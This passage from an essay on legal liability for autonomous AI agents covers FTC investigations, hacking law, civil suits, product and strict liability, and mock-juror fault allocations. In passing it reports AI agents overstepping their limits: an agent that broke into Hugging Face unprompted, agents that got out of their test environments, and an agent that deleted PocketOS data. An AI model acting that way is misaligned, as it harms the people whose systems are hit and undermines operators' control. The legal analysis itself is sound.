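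Calling an agent a tool also doesn't settle which human should be responsible for it. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He objected to penalising a developer for what its customers might do with a general-purpose tool, and the FTC cancelled the order the following year. His two positions are compatible if whoever uses the tool is responsible, since OpenAI was running its own agents. But in the PocketOS case, that principle would make PocketOS and Crane responsible, and could assign too little responsibility to Anthropic and Anysphere.

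Ferguson stresses audit trails, and Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced. All three matter because an investigator who looks only for a harmful instruction, and finds none, might wrongly clear the company.

The FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan. It reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. In early October, the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* described the inquiry as industry-wide and reported that the agency planned to seek information and testimony from executives. Later that month, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC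 issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios then reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands for evidence are not findings that anyone broke the law.

### Hacking without a hacker

Criminal law is harder to apply. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face incident would make them read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

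The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to help the company, prosecutors could prove what the employee intended and, in many cases, hold the company responsible for it. But an AI agent carried out the break-in, no human at OpenAI intended it, and the law does not recognise the agent as having an intention that could be attributed to the company.

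Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not consider charges under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, was more optimistic, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. After several incidents, Kajunju argued, another one would be at least "knowing".

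Repeated incidents make it much easier to prove carelessness. But knowing that agents sometimes break into other companies is not the same as knowing that they are breaking into a particular one, or wanting them to. Lawyers usually describe going ahead despite a known risk as recklessness. Kajunju's argument would be stronger if staff had seen an attack in progress and let it continue.

Under a law that requires intent, an agent's autonomy can protect the company that runs it. If staff ordered a break-in, the agent was just their tool, but if the agent broke in unprompted, there may be no crime. Prosecutors who overestimate the agent's autonomy could therefore miss an order that someone gave, and if they underestimate it, they could accuse staff of planning a break-in that took the staff by surprise.

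A civil case may test this first. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group is not seeking money. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". California's ban on the autonomy defence may not help the group much, because the computer-access law generally requires that a person acted knowingly. The ban stops a company from blaming its agent, but it does not establish that anyone at the company knew what the agent was doing.

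Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley disagrees with the White House and much of his own party on this issue. Bailey doubted that amending the hacking law would help, since such laws are supposed to apply to every technology in the same way.

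### Rules that don't need a guilty mind

Civil law offers several ways to make a company pay for harm that nobody intended. Ohm told the senators that state negligence and product liability claims might already apply. The agent's autonomy matters more for some claims than for others.

| Rule | What the injured party has to show | Does it matter how autonomous the agent was? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | Someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised | Yes. If nobody directed the agent, there may be no intent |
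| Negligence | The company was careless and the harm was foreseeable | Yes. Unexpected behaviour is harder to foresee |
| Employer-style liability | The agent did wrong while doing the company's work | Partly. An agent with its own aim may fall outside that work |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm | Not much. Unpredictable behaviour may be the defect |
| Strict liability for hazardous activity | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm | Not in the particular case, though the general risk from agents matters |
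| Joint liability | Two or more parties are liable for the same harm | Not directly. It depends on how those parties became liable |

**Employer-style liability.** An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. When a jury assigns fault to an employee, the court adds it to the employer's share. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%, which exceeded the 60% threshold at which a single defendant can be required to pay all the damages.

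If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, the deployer would bear all of the agent's fault, as P167 thought it should. Nguyen and colleagues argue for this on policy grounds: a company usually can't escape liability by saying that an employee made the decision, so letting it escape by blaming an AI would give it a reason to replace its staff with AI.

An employer is usually still liable when an employee acts independently, but generally not when the employee abandons the job to pursue something purely personal. Courts would need an equivalent test for AI agents, such as whether the agent's aim still served its assigned task. By that test, the PocketOS deletion would probably count as part of the job. A jury that wrongly believed an agent had an agenda of its own might not hold the company liable.

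The comparison would also require somebody to decide what counts as reasonable care for software. Some of the mock jurors applied that standard to the AI, but courts have no settled version of it. Several companies could also claim not to be the employer. If PocketOS was the employer, its customers might be able to claim against it, but PocketOS could not use the rule to recover its own losses from Anthropic or Railway.

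The plaintiffs in Benavides relied on **strict product liability**, which can hold a manufacturer liable even if it wasn't careless. Nguyen and colleagues quote the classic argument for this rule from a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court, who reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. The argument applies equally well to a bottle or an autonomous agent. But no US state has passed a strict liability law specifically for AI products.

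The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm it causes by behaving that way. Arguing that an agent behaved unexpectedly therefore seems more likely to support a claim against its manufacturer than to defeat it.

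Unpredictability could still help a manufacturer, because the directive generally excuses manufacturers for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. PocketOS and Hugging Face would therefore both have had to rely on other law after their incidents in 2026.

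**Strict liability for hazardous activities.** US courts can make defendants pay for harm caused by activities such as blasting with dynamite, however careful they were, because these activities remain seriously risky even with reasonable care. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI fits this description. AI companies acknowledge that their models can find and exploit security flaws and that no safeguards are perfect. Under strict liability, judges and juries would no longer have to work out what reasonable care looks like in a field that changes every few months.

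Under this rule, a company would gain nothing by showing that its agent acted independently. If anything, evidence that agents in general are hard to control would strengthen the case for applying it. But courts have traditionally reserved the rule for physical harm, and Porcaro concedes that stolen data and financial losses are a harder case. Ohm's proposal largely avoids this problem, because he asked senators to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

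Porcaro would make the hosting provider and the model's user jointly liable. That could be harsh on a small business that followed every instruction and had no way to prevent the harm. Such a business would be in a legal version of Elish's moral crumple zone, although it could at least insure against the liability.

**Joint and several liability** lets the victim collect the full compensation from any one of the liable parties, which can then try to recover the others' shares. Without it, each party pays only its own share, and the victim goes without the share of any party that can't pay.

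Suppose the victim of the manuscript leak lost $100,000 and the user can't pay anything. The victim's compensation then depends on both the liability rule and how the juror divides the blame.

| Juror's final answer | Each party pays only its own share | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| P167 (victim 10, deployer 55, user 35) | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P033 (victim 25, deployer 30, user 45) | $30,000 | $75,000 |

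P033's answer costs the victim $25,000 more than P167's if each party pays only its own share. Joint liability reduces the difference to $15,000 because it compensates the victim for fault shifted to the user, but not for fault shifted to the victim.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The EU directive already applies a form of joint liability to companies liable for the same damage. One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that it has to pay for everyone. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned a liability rule, either with or without a sharp threshold. As they adjusted the percentages of fault, a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

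Few participants changed their answers enough to cross a threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 answers from people who knew about a threshold and 3 of 131 from people who did not. One person, after learning that a company with at least 51% of the fault might have to pay everyone's share, raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51% and justified this with an assumption that wasn't in the story. For the version of joint liability in which any fault is enough, the estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, but the margin of error includes effects as large as 7.5 points.

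Joint liability also doesn't let a victim collect from a company that the jury considers blameless. The participant who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data saw no separate reason to blame the company that deployed it. A juror who still held that view after removing the AI from the allocation would give the company no fault.
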